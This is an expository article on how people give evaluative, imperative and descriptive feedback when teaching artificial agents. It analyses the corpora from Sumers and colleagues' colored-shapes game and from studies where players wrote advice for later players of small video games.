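# Evaluative, imperative and descriptive feedback in corpora of people teaching agents

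## Three kinds of feedback, and what each one is about

Evaluative, imperative and descriptive feedback are three kinds of message that people send when they teach someone or something to do a task. Evaluative feedback praises or criticizes what the learner just did. Imperative feedback states what the learner should do or should have done. Descriptive feedback states what is valuable or how the task works. The terms matter most in work on artificial agents, meaning robots and programs that choose their own actions, because an agent that learns from ordinary speech has to handle all three. To find out how people teach, researchers have had them teach in games and small simulated worlds and recorded what they wrote or said. A teaching-language corpus is a collection of such messages and the context in which people sent them.

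### A robot in the wrong room

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards From Linguistic Feedback*, take a household cleaning robot as their example. Its maker can program in advance how it plugs itself in, but not where the owner wants it to charge, because that varies from home to home. Say the owner wants it in the living room and finds it in the kitchen. She could say "Bad robot." She could say "You should have gone to the living room." Or she could say "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen." (The two longer sentences are the paper's own. Its example of praise is "Great job", for a robot that has charged in the right place.)

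A person would work out roughly the same thing from any of these remarks, but a robot that knows nothing about its owner's tastes would not. The evaluative "Bad robot" shows that something was wrong, but not whether it was the room, the hour, the outlet or the scratch the robot left on the door frame. The imperative "You should have gone to the living room" identifies one better option for that occasion, but not why it was better. The descriptive complaint about the kitchen applies most widely, since it is also relevant to cleaning there or passing through, but the robot could still try the bathroom next.

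### States, actions, features and rewards

Sumers and colleagues define the difference using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions earn reward. The *teacher* knows which outcomes are valuable and sends messages. The *learner* acts, and must infer from the messages what the teacher values. A *state* is the situation the learner is in (battery low, in the hallway, owner cooking), and an *action* is something it can do there. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions, such as the robot's trip from the hallway to the kitchen outlet.

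A *feature* is a property that a given action in a given state either has or lacks. Written φ(s,a), the features form a list of ones and zeros, one entry per property. The *reward function* R is the rule that assigns a value to each action in each state, and here it takes a simple form:

R(s,a) = w · φ(s,a)

The letter w stands for a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, so an action is worth the sum of the weights of the features it has. The weights are the teacher's preferences. The learner can see the features but not the weights, so learning from feedback means estimating the weights.

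Suppose there are three features: the robot is in the living room, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot and its owner are both in the kitchen. Their weights, invented for this example, are 6, −1 and −7. Charging in the living room has the features (1, 0, 0) and is worth 6. Charging in the kitchen without the owner there has the features (0, 1, 0) and is worth −1. Charging in the kitchen while the owner cooks has the features (0, 1, 1) and is worth −8. Without discounting, the value of a trajectory is the sum of the values of its steps.

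The third feature is needed because a weighted sum can't otherwise represent a combination that matters more than its parts. The combination does seem to matter here, since Sumers and colleagues read "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" as a complaint about the times when human and robot are both in it. The method therefore works only if someone first chooses a sensible list of features. More fundamentally, it assumes that the teacher has stable weights to find. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out that a true reward function may not exist where the standard is personal taste, which can be inconsistent.

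### What the words refer to

The three types of feedback differ in what they refer to. Evaluative feedback refers to past behavior, imperative feedback to particular actions, and descriptive feedback to features. Linking an utterance to the things it is about is called *grounding*. The examples below come from a corpus that Sumers and colleagues collected in a game. One player steers a robot to pick up colored shapes, and another, who can see what the shapes are worth, comments by chat.

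One teacher wrote, "Keep it up excellent." This is evaluative feedback, and it refers to the trajectory the learner has just completed. It doesn't mention shapes or colors, so the learner can get information from it only by remembering what it did.

Praise can depend on the learner's earlier attempts as well as its latest one. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell on a grid as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the workers moved a slider running from punishment (−50) to reward (50). In the last of three rounds, all the dogs took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green cells but was longer than necessary. Workers whose dog had earlier walked straight through the green gave the first step of that route 9.8 on average. Those who had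 already watched the mediocre route twice gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had begun with the best route gave it −10.8. Individual scores varied widely, but on average the same step earned mild praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before, so a learner that treats "good" as a fixed score for an action will sometimes misinterpret the teacher.

"Top left would have been better" is imperative feedback, even though it isn't grammatically an imperative, because the types are defined by what the feedback refers to, not by the form of the verb. It refers to actions the learner could have taken, here collecting the objects in one corner of the screen. Sumers and colleagues describe such feedback as a command in retrospect. It can also identify something the learner should not have done. To use the feedback in this example, the learner needs to know what was in the top left corner,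 but its own behavior hardly matters.

"I think Yellow is bad" is descriptive feedback. The word "bad" is critical, but it describes a color, which is a feature of the objects. The learner can apply the feedback in the next round, with new objects in new places, without recalling the last round.

Descriptive feedback is also the most loosely defined of the three types. When the task is to infer someone's preferences, it means statements about which features are good or bad. Sumers and colleagues note that in other settings it may describe how the world works, meaning which actions lead to which outcomes. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) goes further and counts any declarative statement about the task. Under that definition, "the kitchen door sticks" and "yellow is bad" are both descriptive, although only the second expresses a preference. A broader definition therefore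 increases the share of messages classified as descriptive.

Metz and colleagues have a similar trio (evaluate, instruct, describe), but they define it by what the speaker intends, and they add a fourth option for feedback without any intention, such as a grimace. They record separately whether feedback concerns a specific instance or a general feature, and whether it concerns something the person observed or something hypothetical. In these terms, evaluative feedback is mostly about an observed instance, imperative feedback about an instance that did not happen, and descriptive feedback about a feature. Intention and grammar can differ, as in one of their descriptive examples, a rule that a household robot should always use a special cleaner on wooden surfaces. The rule sounds like an order, but it covers a whole class of surfaces, so classifying feedback by what it refers to would also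 make it descriptive.

### What education research contributed

Sumers and colleagues took the three types from research on how teachers comment on students' work. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, define feedback as information from an agent (a teacher, a book, the student's own experience) about aspects of a person's performance or understanding. Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, lists in a table a dozen kinds of feedback that researchers had studied, roughly from simple to complex. Three of them correspond closely to the types above. "Verification" is telling students whether an answer was right, "correct response" is giving them the right answer with no further information, and "attribute isolation" is drawing their attention to the central attributes of the concept they are learning.

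The fit is good but not perfect, because "evaluative" covers both comments on the task and comments on the person, which Hattie and Timperley separate. They found praise to be among the weakest forms of feedback, with an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations on achievement. Someone who says "Good job" may be judging the answer or encouraging the person who gave it. Encouragement is less useful to a machine that infers preferences, since people may offer it whether or not the behavior was good.

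Sumers and colleagues repeat a claim from the same literature that descriptive feedback is generally the most effective. The closest test is *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* (2015), a meta-analysis of 40 studies. Telling students only whether they were right or wrong had an effect size of 0.05, compared with 0.32 for giving the correct answer and 0.49 for elaborated feedback, such as an explanation. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies and found the same ordering with different categories: 0.24 for reward and punishment, 0.46 for corrective feedback, and 0.99 for feedback rich in information. However, its "corrective" category includes both right-or-wrong verdicts and correct answers, so it mixes evaluative and imperative feedback, and results varied widely within every category.

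Shute is more cautious about explanation. She reports an experiment in which students who had read a long passage learned more efficiently from the correct answer alone than from longer explanations. All this evidence also comes from students acquiring knowledge or a skill that has right answers, whereas the robot in the kitchen is trying to discover what one particular person likes. It seems plausible that a statement about features helps there too, but classroom effect sizes can't establish it.

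The education literature also allows other divisions. Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) started from Shute too, but in *LLF-Bench*, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents that learn from language, they divided feedback into feedback on current performance, suggestions for future behavior, and explanations of past behavior. These categories depend partly on time, so "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" could explain why the last charge was bad or suggest where not to charge next. Sumers and colleagues would classify it as descriptive either way.

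### Algorithms that accepted one kind of input

The division also comes from machine learning, where each type of feedback already had its own algorithms. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which learns from positive and negative signals. It estimates how much the trainer would reward each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues based their algorithm, COACH, on the lesson of the virtual dog, so it treats a signal as a judgment of how much better or worse an action was than the learner's current habits. Both algorithms accept only evaluative input. Algorithms that learn from demonstrations or corrections take what amounts to imperative input, because the person shows or names the right action. Others use descriptive text, such as general information about a task, so that they need less training.

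Sumers and colleagues added a common framework. A learner first decides which type an utterance belongs to, which determines what the utterance refers to. Whatever the type, the learner then draws a conclusion about the weights w.

### Soliciting and eliciting

When an algorithm accepts only one kind of input, researchers have to ask people for that kind. Sumers and colleagues call this *soliciting* a specific form of language or signal. Knox and Stone told people in their instructions that they would train an agent to play Tetris "through positive and negative reinforcement". The practice is still common. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants watched a simulated robot arm deviate from the desired path and typed a correction. In *QuickLAP* (2025), participants corrected a simulated robot arm with a hand controller and explained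 their corrections aloud.

*Eliciting* means setting up a situation in which people want to teach, and recording whatever they say. Only this method can show how often people use each type of feedback. If the instructions ask for corrections, nearly all the feedback will be corrections, and their share will reflect the instructions. Program-generated feedback, as in LLF-Bench, has the same limitation because its designers set the proportion of each type.

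Soliciting particular types of feedback can also hide other types that people are trying to give. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people who could send only a reward signal used it to steer the learner's next action as well as to judge the last one. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, their earlier paper, describes the experiment in detail. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake. They used the mouse to send positive or negative messages, and could attach a message to an object by clicking on it. The instructions explicitly ruled out telling Sophie what to do. All but three participants at least once rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Such a reward makes little sense as a comment on anything Sophie had done, so the researchers took it to mean "use this next".

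In the log, each of those messages is a number between −1 and 1. Anyone counting types from the log would have wrongly classified all the feedback as evaluative. The learning algorithm also wrongly treated each hint as an evaluation of the previous action. Several participants noticed that clicking on objects "did not seem to be working", and many stopped doing it. When Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate channel for guidance, the robot learned significantly better on several measures.

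The technical reason for soliciting has weakened since then. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that learns from general language feedback, and shows cases in which rich feedback allows exponentially faster learning than reward alone. But people may not give rich feedback unprompted. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how users respond to chatbots' mistakes, participants often gave vague feedback, and one said it was hard to explain why a response is wrong.

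Eliciting feedback doesn't remove the researcher's influence either. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that people volunteer from feedback they give on request, and researchers can let teachers choose their own words but still control when they give feedback. In the colored-shapes game, the learner moves first and the teacher writes afterwards. The teacher can give advice for the next round but can't say "go left" while the robot is moving, so such instructions can't appear in the count.

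## The colored-shapes game: 104 pairs of teachers and learners

To see how people teach when nobody tells them how, Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them play the colored-shapes game in pairs. One person in each pair was the teacher, and the other was the learner, who steered the robot. Everyone earned $1.50, plus a bonus of up to $1.00 based on the learner's score, which depended only on what the robot picked up. This gave teachers a reason to teach well but no reason to favor one kind of message.

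### Eight seconds of steering, then a comment

After the instructions and a practice level, each pair played ten episodes. Each episode had a new level with 20 objects, five in each corner of the screen. The learner steered the robot with the arrow keys for eight seconds, enough time to reach only one corner. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, and the episode's score was the sum of the points for the objects the robot collected. The learner saw only colored shapes, while the teacher also saw the points but could only watch until the eight seconds ran out. The teacher could then write as many chat messages as they wanted, with no time limit.

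The route did not affect the score, so Sumers and colleagues treat an episode as a single choice of a corner and one or more of the five objects in it. Five objects can form 31 such combinations, so four corners give 124 possible choices. The game has no locked doors, tools or enemies, and once the learner knows the controls, teachers have hardly anything left to explain about how the world works. Descriptive feedback in this corpus should therefore nearly always be about what is valuable.

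Suppose the robot collects a pink square worth 9, a pink triangle worth 2 and a yellow circle worth −5, for a score of 6. (The episode is invented, but the values are possible.) "Good job" would be fair for the total, but it would also credit the yellow circle. "You should have skipped the one on the left" would identify the mistake, but the level is over and the next one will have something else on the left. "Yellow is bad" is shorter and applies to every remaining level.

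While the teacher was writing, both players could see the score and the bonus so far. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that this leaked information about the teacher's preferences to the learner, but they found it important for keeping people engaged. It also made some feedback partly redundant, since "Not a good move" adds little for a learner who can see a score of −12. Praise could add a little more, because only the teacher knew what the other corners had held and so whether a score of 8 was the best available or a third of the best. Even so, human learners depended on evaluative feedback much less than a household robot would if it heard only "Bad robot".

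### Thirty-six sets of preferences

Sumers and colleagues assigned each teacher a reward function instead of using the teacher's own preferences, so that they could check whether a learner had inferred it correctly. The function determined what the objects looked like, with color showing whether an object's value was positive or negative and shape showing how large it was. In one function, pink triangles were worth 1 to 3 points and pink squares 8 to 10. The three colors (pink, blue and yellow) could be assigned in six ways, as could the three shapes (circles, squares and triangles), which makes 36 functions.

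All 104 pairs played levels with the same points in the same corners, so researchers can compare their scores directly. The colors and shapes differed between pairs, so one teacher might recommend pink squares on a level where another warned against them. Because no color is good or bad throughout the corpus, a program can't do well by memorizing that a particular color is good.

Shape words are harder to handle than color words under this scheme. A square in the positive color has a high value and a square in the negative color has a large negative value, so "squares are good" is false as a general statement. A teacher who writes it is relying on the learner to fill in the color. Sumers and colleagues illustrate their method with the message "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!", which makes sense only if the listener understands that the squares should be pink. Each combination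 of color and shape therefore needs its own feature, as with the robot and its owner in the kitchen. The corpus message "The light-blue squares are high valued" is about one such combination, whereas "I think Yellow is bad" covers yellow objects of every shape.

With three colors and three shapes, there are only nine kinds of object. A teacher can convey most of the preferences in one sentence naming the best color and the best shape, and could describe them almost completely in two or three. There is much less to teach here than in most real tasks, which limits how long teachers can keep describing before they repeat themselves.

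### From chat messages to labels

The published frequencies of the three types come from a classifier, not hand counts. Sumers and colleagues first split every chat message at exclamation marks, periods, commas and semicolons, and treated each piece as a separate utterance. To train the classifier, they labeled 685 utterances from pilot experiments. They represented each utterance by its single words and pairs of neighboring words, with TF-IDF weighting, which gives less weight to words found in many utterances. They then trained a logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from each word or pair, to predict the labels. Its input did not include what the robot had done or which objects were on the screen.

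This method suits the game because the vocabulary is small. Teachers used predictable words for the colors, although what one called "pink" another might call "magenta", "purple" or "violet". Their messages were also brief, and often named a feature or a place without saying whether it was good. A reader can tell that the complete message "pink circles" is about a feature and that "top left" is about a place to go, and a classifier that uses only the words has a good chance of doing so too.

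The classifier's weighted F1 was .86. F1 combines a classifier's precision and recall on one type of utterance. For imperatives, precision is the share of utterances labeled "imperative" that really are imperative, and recall is the share of real imperatives that the classifier finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either measure is low. The weighted F1 averages the scores for the three types in proportion to how common each type is.

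Rare types therefore have little effect on it. If imperatives made up 6% of the labeled utterances, a classifier that missed all of them could still reach .86 by averaging about .915 on the other two types. There is no reason to think this classifier did so badly, since phrases such as "top left" are easy to spot. But the .86 mostly reflects how well it separated evaluative from descriptive feedback, so it is much weaker evidence for any count of imperatives.

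The classifier also had no category for messages that weren't feedback. Sumers and colleagues defined it to assign every utterance to one of the three types, but some teachers misunderstood the task or wrote about unrelated things, and others used the chat to express frustration with learners who didn't listen. Sumers and colleagues kept these messages because people naturally produce them in such a setting. That is a good reason for anyone building a system that has to cope with real users, but it makes the counts of each type less accurate, since an off-topic remark or an outburst at an inattentive learner adds to one of the three totals, most plausibly the evaluative one.

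### How often each type occurred

Sumers and colleagues found evaluative feedback in 63% of the 1,040 episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%, or about 655, 354 and 62 episodes. They counted episodes rather than utterances, so a teacher who wrote "great, nice work, keep going" added one to the evaluative total, the same as a teacher who wrote "great".

The paper also reports a total of 1,040 messages, which is exactly 104 pairs times ten episodes. This can't be the number of individual chat messages, because teachers sometimes sent several per episode. The total makes sense if everything a teacher wrote after one episode counts as one message. It also includes blanks, because the game allowed teachers to send nothing.

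The three percentages add up to 103%. If every episode contained at least one type, the average would be 1.03 types per episode, and at most about 3% of episodes could have contained more than one. That would make mixed feedback very unusual. But blank episodes change the calculation, because they add nothing to the total and leave room for more mixing elsewhere. The exact relation is:

share with two types + 2 × share with all three = 3% + share with none

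If teachers wrote nothing in 10% of episodes, for instance, as many as 13% could have contained two types. The percentages are also rounded, so the 3% could be anything from 1.5% to 4.5%. The published figures alone therefore don't determine how often teachers mixed types, although mixing could only have been very frequent if teachers wrote nothing in many episodes.

The labeling procedure probably misses some mixing as well, because it separates two types only if the teacher put punctuation between them or sent them as separate messages. "Good job, avoid yellow" becomes two utterances with two labels, while "Good job but avoid yellow" gets one label, even though it also contains both praise and a statement about a color. People who type quickly in a chat window often leave out commas, so 1.03 is more likely to be too low than too high.

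Even allowing somewhat for this, teachers seem to have mixed feedback types mainly by switching between episodes, and less often within a single comment, so the most recent comment is a poor guide to what the teacher can provide. A teacher who has just written "nice" may have explained the colors three rounds ago, and a learner that kept only the latest message would have lost the explanation.

### Why teachers rarely gave instructions

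Only about one episode in seventeen contained an imperative, although much research on robots and language has concentrated on commands. Sumers and colleagues consider this reasonable for the task, because specifying the best trajectory in words is harder than describing the features to look for. "Top left would have been better" narrows 124 choices to 31, but it doesn't tell the learner which of the five objects to take and which to avoid. To be more specific, a teacher would have had to identify individual shapes in a cluster by their positions. Apparently none did, since all the imperative language in the experiment referred to a whole cluster.

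A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) used a very similar game, again with five objects in each corner, eight seconds of steering and ten rounds. The objects were now worth either +1 or −1, and they differed in color, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. Some teachers saw the objects' values, locations and appearance. Others saw only the values and locations, so they had to refer to places and actions.

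The teachers who could see the features mostly talked about features. In a first experiment with the same game, one described the rule as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The teachers who couldn't see the features wrote comments such as "top left the top 2 are negative". They sent more text than the others, and one gave the value of every object in every round, but their learners still had lower total scores and a poorer grasp of which objects were good. Both teachers and learners rated the version with hidden features as hard. A follow-up with a more orderly arrangement of objects gave the same result, although the original layout may have contributed, since an untidy cluster is difficult to describe.

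The same study also shows that teachers knew what the learner should have done but had difficulty putting it into words. Some teachers had no way to write to the learner and instead replayed the level while the learner watched. They achieved the highest possible score in 1,078 of 1,430 replays (75%). A demonstration like this provides the same information as a complete imperative, because it shows exactly which actions the learner should have taken. Teachers could easily provide that information with the arrow keys, even when the features were hidden from them. Teachers who had only a chat window described features if they could. The 6% therefore depends heavily on the medium, and a version of the game in which teachers could point at objects might have produced many more imperatives.

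*Show or tell?* doesn't sort its messages into the three types, so it can't show directly that hiding the features increases the share of imperatives. "Top left the top 2 are negative" describes two particular objects, so it isn't exactly an instruction. It is closer to imperative than to descriptive feedback only because it refers to places the robot could have gone, not to a feature that will appear again.

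Defining imperatives without regard to grammar also keeps their number down. "Go for the squares next time" is a command, but it refers to a feature and names no cluster. All the imperatives that Sumers and colleagues found referred to a cluster, so messages like this presumably counted as descriptive. Part of the 34% counted as descriptive may therefore be commands phrased in terms of colors and shapes.

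Timing must have discouraged instructions too. The teacher could write only after a level's corners were gone, and naming a color that would come up again took less effort.

### From describing to judging

The overall percentages do not show how feedback changed over the ten episodes. Teachers began with a larger share of descriptive feedback and moved toward evaluative feedback as their learners' scores improved. Sumers and colleagues plot this trend but do not give percentages for each episode in the text, so its direction is clearer than its size. Their data and code are public, so others could count the types episode by episode.

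The learners improved, but over the ten levels they averaged 44.3% of the highest possible score. That average includes the early levels, when they knew little or nothing about the teacher's preferences. The mean score was 8.53 points. To train one of their artificial learners, Sumers and colleagues reduced the number of episodes with positive scores to match the number with negative scores, which left 388 episodes. This implies that about 194 episodes, a little under a fifth of the corpus, had negative scores. Teachers were therefore usually commenting on a gain, and much of the evaluative feedback was probably praise.

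Sumers and colleagues interpret the trend as *scaffolding*, a term they take from Shute's review of research on feedback. Scaffolding is support that a teacher withdraws as a student becomes able to manage alone. In this reading, a teacher first uses descriptions to correct specific behavior and then, once the learner is doing well, mostly confirms that it is on the right track.

Sumers and colleagues also describe the change in reinforcement learning terms, as a move from off-policy feedback to on-policy evaluation. A policy is a learner's rule for choosing actions. On-policy feedback evaluates what the learner's current policy led it to do, while off-policy feedback provides information that doesn't depend on what it did. In the first episode, the learner knows nothing about the teacher's preferences and picks a corner more or less at random. If the teacher writes "bad", the learner has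 reason to doubt one choice out of 124 but little idea which of the others to try. If the teacher writes "pink squares", the learner knows what to look for. By the eighth episode, the learner may be heading for pink squares on its own, and then "good job" is enough for it to know to continue.

The scaffolding interpretation is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits the trend. There are only nine kinds of object, so a teacher can run out of things to describe after a few rounds. The chat window still opens after every episode, and "nice" is easy to write. Teachers would then move from description to praise even if they ignored how well the learner was doing.

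The sixth level provides some evidence against this. Learners scored poorly on it, and feedback shifted back from evaluative toward descriptive. Boredom, or a lack of anything new to say, should have affected the sixth level at least as much as the fifth. The reversal suggests that teachers were responding to the learner's performance, and that they would repeat an explanation if it didn't seem to have worked.

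The sixth level is still only one level, and all the pairs faced the same underlying arrangement of points on it, so whatever made it hard affected every pair. Perhaps the best corner on that level depended on a distinction that few teachers had mentioned, such as the difference between a small gain and a large one. Teachers would then have had something new to describe, whether or not the score was low. Comparing pairs within the level would help to show whether teachers were responding to performance or to the new distinction. If they were responding to performance, teachers whose learners did well should have continued to praise them, and the return to description should have come mainly from teachers whose learners did badly.

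## Advice written for the next player of a video game

The teachers in the colored-shapes game knew what every object was worth and watched every round. In two other studies, people played small video games without knowing the rules, then wrote advice for a stranger who would play after them. These writers had to discover what was valuable, which some never did, and none of them saw their reader play.

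### Two lives and an inherited message

In *Growing knowledge culturally across generations to solve novel, complex tasks*, Tessler, Tsividis and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and arranged them in ten chains of eight. Everyone played the same ten games. Each game showed colored squares on a grid, and the player moved one of them with the arrow keys. Players were told that the space bar did something in some games, but they had to work out the rest, including the goal.

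The video games give players far more to explain than the colored-shapes game does. In the one called Zelda, the player has to pick up a key and reach a door. Monsters kill the player on contact, but the player can destroy one by standing next to it and pressing the space bar. The key, door and monsters all look like plain colored squares. In Avoid George, a yellow square (George) turns green squares purple. The player can turn them back, and wins if at least one is still green after about twenty seconds. Other games involve pushing boxes into holes, or crossing poison that is safe only after drinking an antidote.

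Each person had two lives per game, and each game had four to six levels that tended to get harder. After finishing the game or losing both lives, the player wrote a message to the next person in the chain, who read it before starting and could still see it while playing. The text box already contained the message the player had received, which they could extend, edit or delete. The instructions let players include any information that might help. Part of the player's bonus of up to $2.00 depended on how well the recipient did.

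Ten chains and ten games make 100 such documents, each with eight successive versions, for a total of 800 messages. The researchers split these into 3,994 sentences. The messages aren't independent, because some players passed on the text with little or no change, and a sentence from the first generation can appear in the corpus up to eight times. The median message length grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. Counted by character, about 80% of the edits were additions, and this share stayed the same throughout. Players who had done well edited more than those who had done badly.

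The advice seems to have worked. First-generation players, who had no message to read, completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and the number rose by about 1.5 with each generation. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person playing alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly the same number of lives. Tessler and colleagues caution that single messages written from scratch might not accumulate knowledge in the same way, since an inherited document is one of the richest ways to pass on text and a useful sentence stays in it unless somebody deletes it.

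### Labeling 3,994 sentences

Another version of the paper, *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), adds an analysis of what the sentences were about. Its codebook has four parts:

- *Dynamics*: whether the sentence is about how the world works, including explanations and what objects can be used for.
- *Policy*: whether the sentence is about what actions to take, including strategies and instructions.
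- *Abstractness*: whether the information is concrete or abstract, with a third option for sentences that admit ignorance or report a specific experience. Concrete sentences refer to objects and actions that would be easy to express in the programming language of the games.
- *Valence*: whether the sentence mentions losing (including death, lost points and getting stuck), mentions winning (including goals and points), or is neutral.

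Two people coded 200 unique sentences and revised the scheme until they agreed closely on every category. The researchers then condensed the scheme into short phrases so that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could label the whole corpus. Using a research tool called Elicit, they gave GPT-3 prompts that listed the possible tags and some sentences people had already labeled. The software chose the tag to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability for the new sentence. Tags such as "true" and "false" gave worse results than tags that spelled out what the category meant. The system reached 78.5% accuracy on the human-labeled sentences.

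For the main analysis, the researchers reduced these tags to five non-overlapping categories. Sentences tagged as ignorance or experience formed one category, whatever else they contained. Any remaining sentence with policy content counted as policy, even if it also had dynamics content, and the rest counted as dynamics. The researchers divided policy and dynamics each into concrete and abstract, and analyzed valence separately.

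The supplement prints a random sample of sentences with their codes. These seven come from it:

| Sentence | Game | Category in the analysis | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You die if you touch one of the moving squares." | Zelda | Concrete dynamics | Losing |
| "Beware, the yellow square can go through walls." | Avoid George | Concrete dynamics | Neutral |
| "Try to get the yellow block." | Push Boulders | Concrete policy | Neutral |
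| "Don't touch red/pink blocks, can grab light blue blocks." | Push Boulders | Concrete policy (also tagged dynamics) | Neutral |
| "Be careful not to box yourself in." | Push Boulders | Abstract policy | Losing |
| "Later levels it is easy to get stuck!" | Push Boulders | Abstract dynamics | Losing |
| "Not sure, was unsuccessful." | Zelda | Ignorance/experience | Losing |

The categories "policy" and "dynamics" only partly match imperative and descriptive feedback. "Try to get the yellow block" is an instruction, so it counts as policy, but Sumers and colleagues would probably classify it as descriptive, like "Go for the squares next time", because it refers to a color. The dynamics statement "the yellow square can go through walls" is descriptive only under the broader definition of that term. It doesn't express a preference, although a player who knows that George is dangerous can use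 it to decide what to do.

The ignorance category also includes sentences that fit no other category, such as "Good luck comrade" and "Red, Orange, pink, green." Having a place for them is an improvement on the colored-shapes classifier. But because they are included, the category's total doesn't measure how often players admitted that they were lost.

### Rules and instructions in equal measure

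Most sentences were either concrete dynamics or concrete policy, in roughly equal proportions. Sentences containing both were counted as policy, so an equal split implies that somewhat more of these sentences contained concrete dynamics than concrete policy. For example, "Don't touch red/pink blocks, can grab light blue blocks" was counted only as policy, even though its second half describes what the player can do.

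Instructions were much more common than in the colored-shapes game, where only 6% of episodes contained an imperative. The difference in definitions explains part of this. The video games probably explain more, because their rules hold on every level, so an instruction to press the space bar next to a monster stays useful for the whole game.

The vast majority of sentences mentioned neither winning nor losing. Players could still point readers to the goal in these sentences, because the valence tag registers only explicit mentions of an outcome. For example, "Try to get the yellow block" counts as neutral, even though the yellow block in Push Boulders appears to be the exit. When sentences did mention an outcome, it was more often losing than winning. One likely reason is that nearly anyone who played badly could report a way to die, while only players who had completed a level knew how to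 win.

Later generations in the chains added far fewer new concrete statements of either kind than the first generation did, and fewer statements of ignorance. Explicit mentions of winning and losing were also most frequent at the start, while abstract policy, such as advice not to get boxed in, tended to increase. The researchers describe this as a natural curriculum, in which people first indicate what to approach and avoid, then explain how the world works and what to do, and finally formulate general strategies.

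But these counts cover only what each generation added. A player in the eighth generation who inherits "You die if you touch one of the moving squares" has no reason to write it again, because the next reader will still see it. So the decline in concrete statements may reflect how complete the document already was, and it doesn't show that experienced players prefer to teach in abstractions. The increase in abstract policy is also uncertain, because its estimated coefficient per generation was 0.19 with an interval from −0.03 to 0.41, which includes zero.

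### Which sentences went with success

In a model that controlled for generation, players who won more levels were more likely to include concrete policy (coefficient 1.33, interval 0.64 to 2.08) and concrete dynamics (0.77, interval 0.04 to 1.54) in their messages, and less likely to include statements of ignorance (−2.31, interval −4.22 to −0.69). This is consistent with players writing down what they had learned.

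A second regression tested whether the content of a message predicted how much of the game its reader completed:

| Content of the message received | Coefficient | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete policy | 0.87 | 0.58 to 1.15 |
| Concrete dynamics | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.04 |
| Abstract policy | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.99 |
| Abstract dynamics | 0.96 | −0.20 to 2.08 |
| Ignorance/experience | 0.20 | −0.93 to 1.22 |
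| Length in characters | 0 | 0 to 0 |

Concrete instructions and concrete rules predicted success about equally well, and their intervals overlap almost completely, so these results give no reason to recommend one over the other. Abstract policy had a smaller coefficient, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Abstract dynamics had the largest coefficient, but players wrote so few such sentences that the estimate is nearly useless. Statements of ignorance did not clearly help.

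The coefficients need careful reading, partly because the model has no intercept, the term that would normally represent how well people do when a message contains none of these kinds of sentence. First-generation players completed almost 20 levels with no advice, so the coefficients for common kinds of sentence may include some success that would have happened anyway. The model also omits the reader's generation and the sender's score. Good players wrote more concrete sentences, and their sentences were presumably also more accurate, so it is hard to separate the kind of content from its quality.

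The result for length is also weaker than it looks. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* concludes that the length of the advice had no effect beyond that of the types of sentence in it. But length was measured in characters, and the other coefficients are given to two decimal places. If the researchers rounded this one the same way, a true value of 0.004 would appear as 0 and still add 0.8 over 200 characters, about the size of the coefficient for concrete dynamics.

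The codebook's biggest omission is accuracy. It has no category for false statements, although the rules of these games are known exactly and someone could check each sentence against them. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) similarly objects that earlier research on transmission chains did not measure the passing on of task knowledge against known rules.

### One message from one player

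In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) did check for errors. They used ten games of the same kind, five of which also appear in Tessler and colleagues' list. Each participant played five of the ten, with 15 lives to complete four levels of each. They recruited 122 people and excluded those who completed no levels in three or more of their games, leaving 120.

These 120 people were randomly assigned to three groups of 40. One group learned only by playing. Another also received messages that people in the first group had written, one message per game from one randomly chosen player. The third received messages from a computer program that had learned the games. No writer inherited a document, so each started with an empty box. The writers had also made many more attempts than the players in the chains, so they had more chance to find out how the game worked.

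Colas and colleagues coded the messages by hand for useful information about game dynamics, how to win and how to lose, and for incorrect information. Of the human messages, 88% covered dynamics, 74% how to lose and 64% how to win, while 11% contained errors. The first three figures add up to 226%, so messages covered an average of 2.26 of the three topics, and at least 26% covered all three.

This can be consistent with the finding that most sentences in the chains mentioned neither winning nor losing. Colas and colleagues counted whole messages, and a message counted if even one sentence was relevant. If a fifth of all sentences mentioned losing, and those sentences were spread at random across messages, 67% of five-sentence messages would contain at least one.

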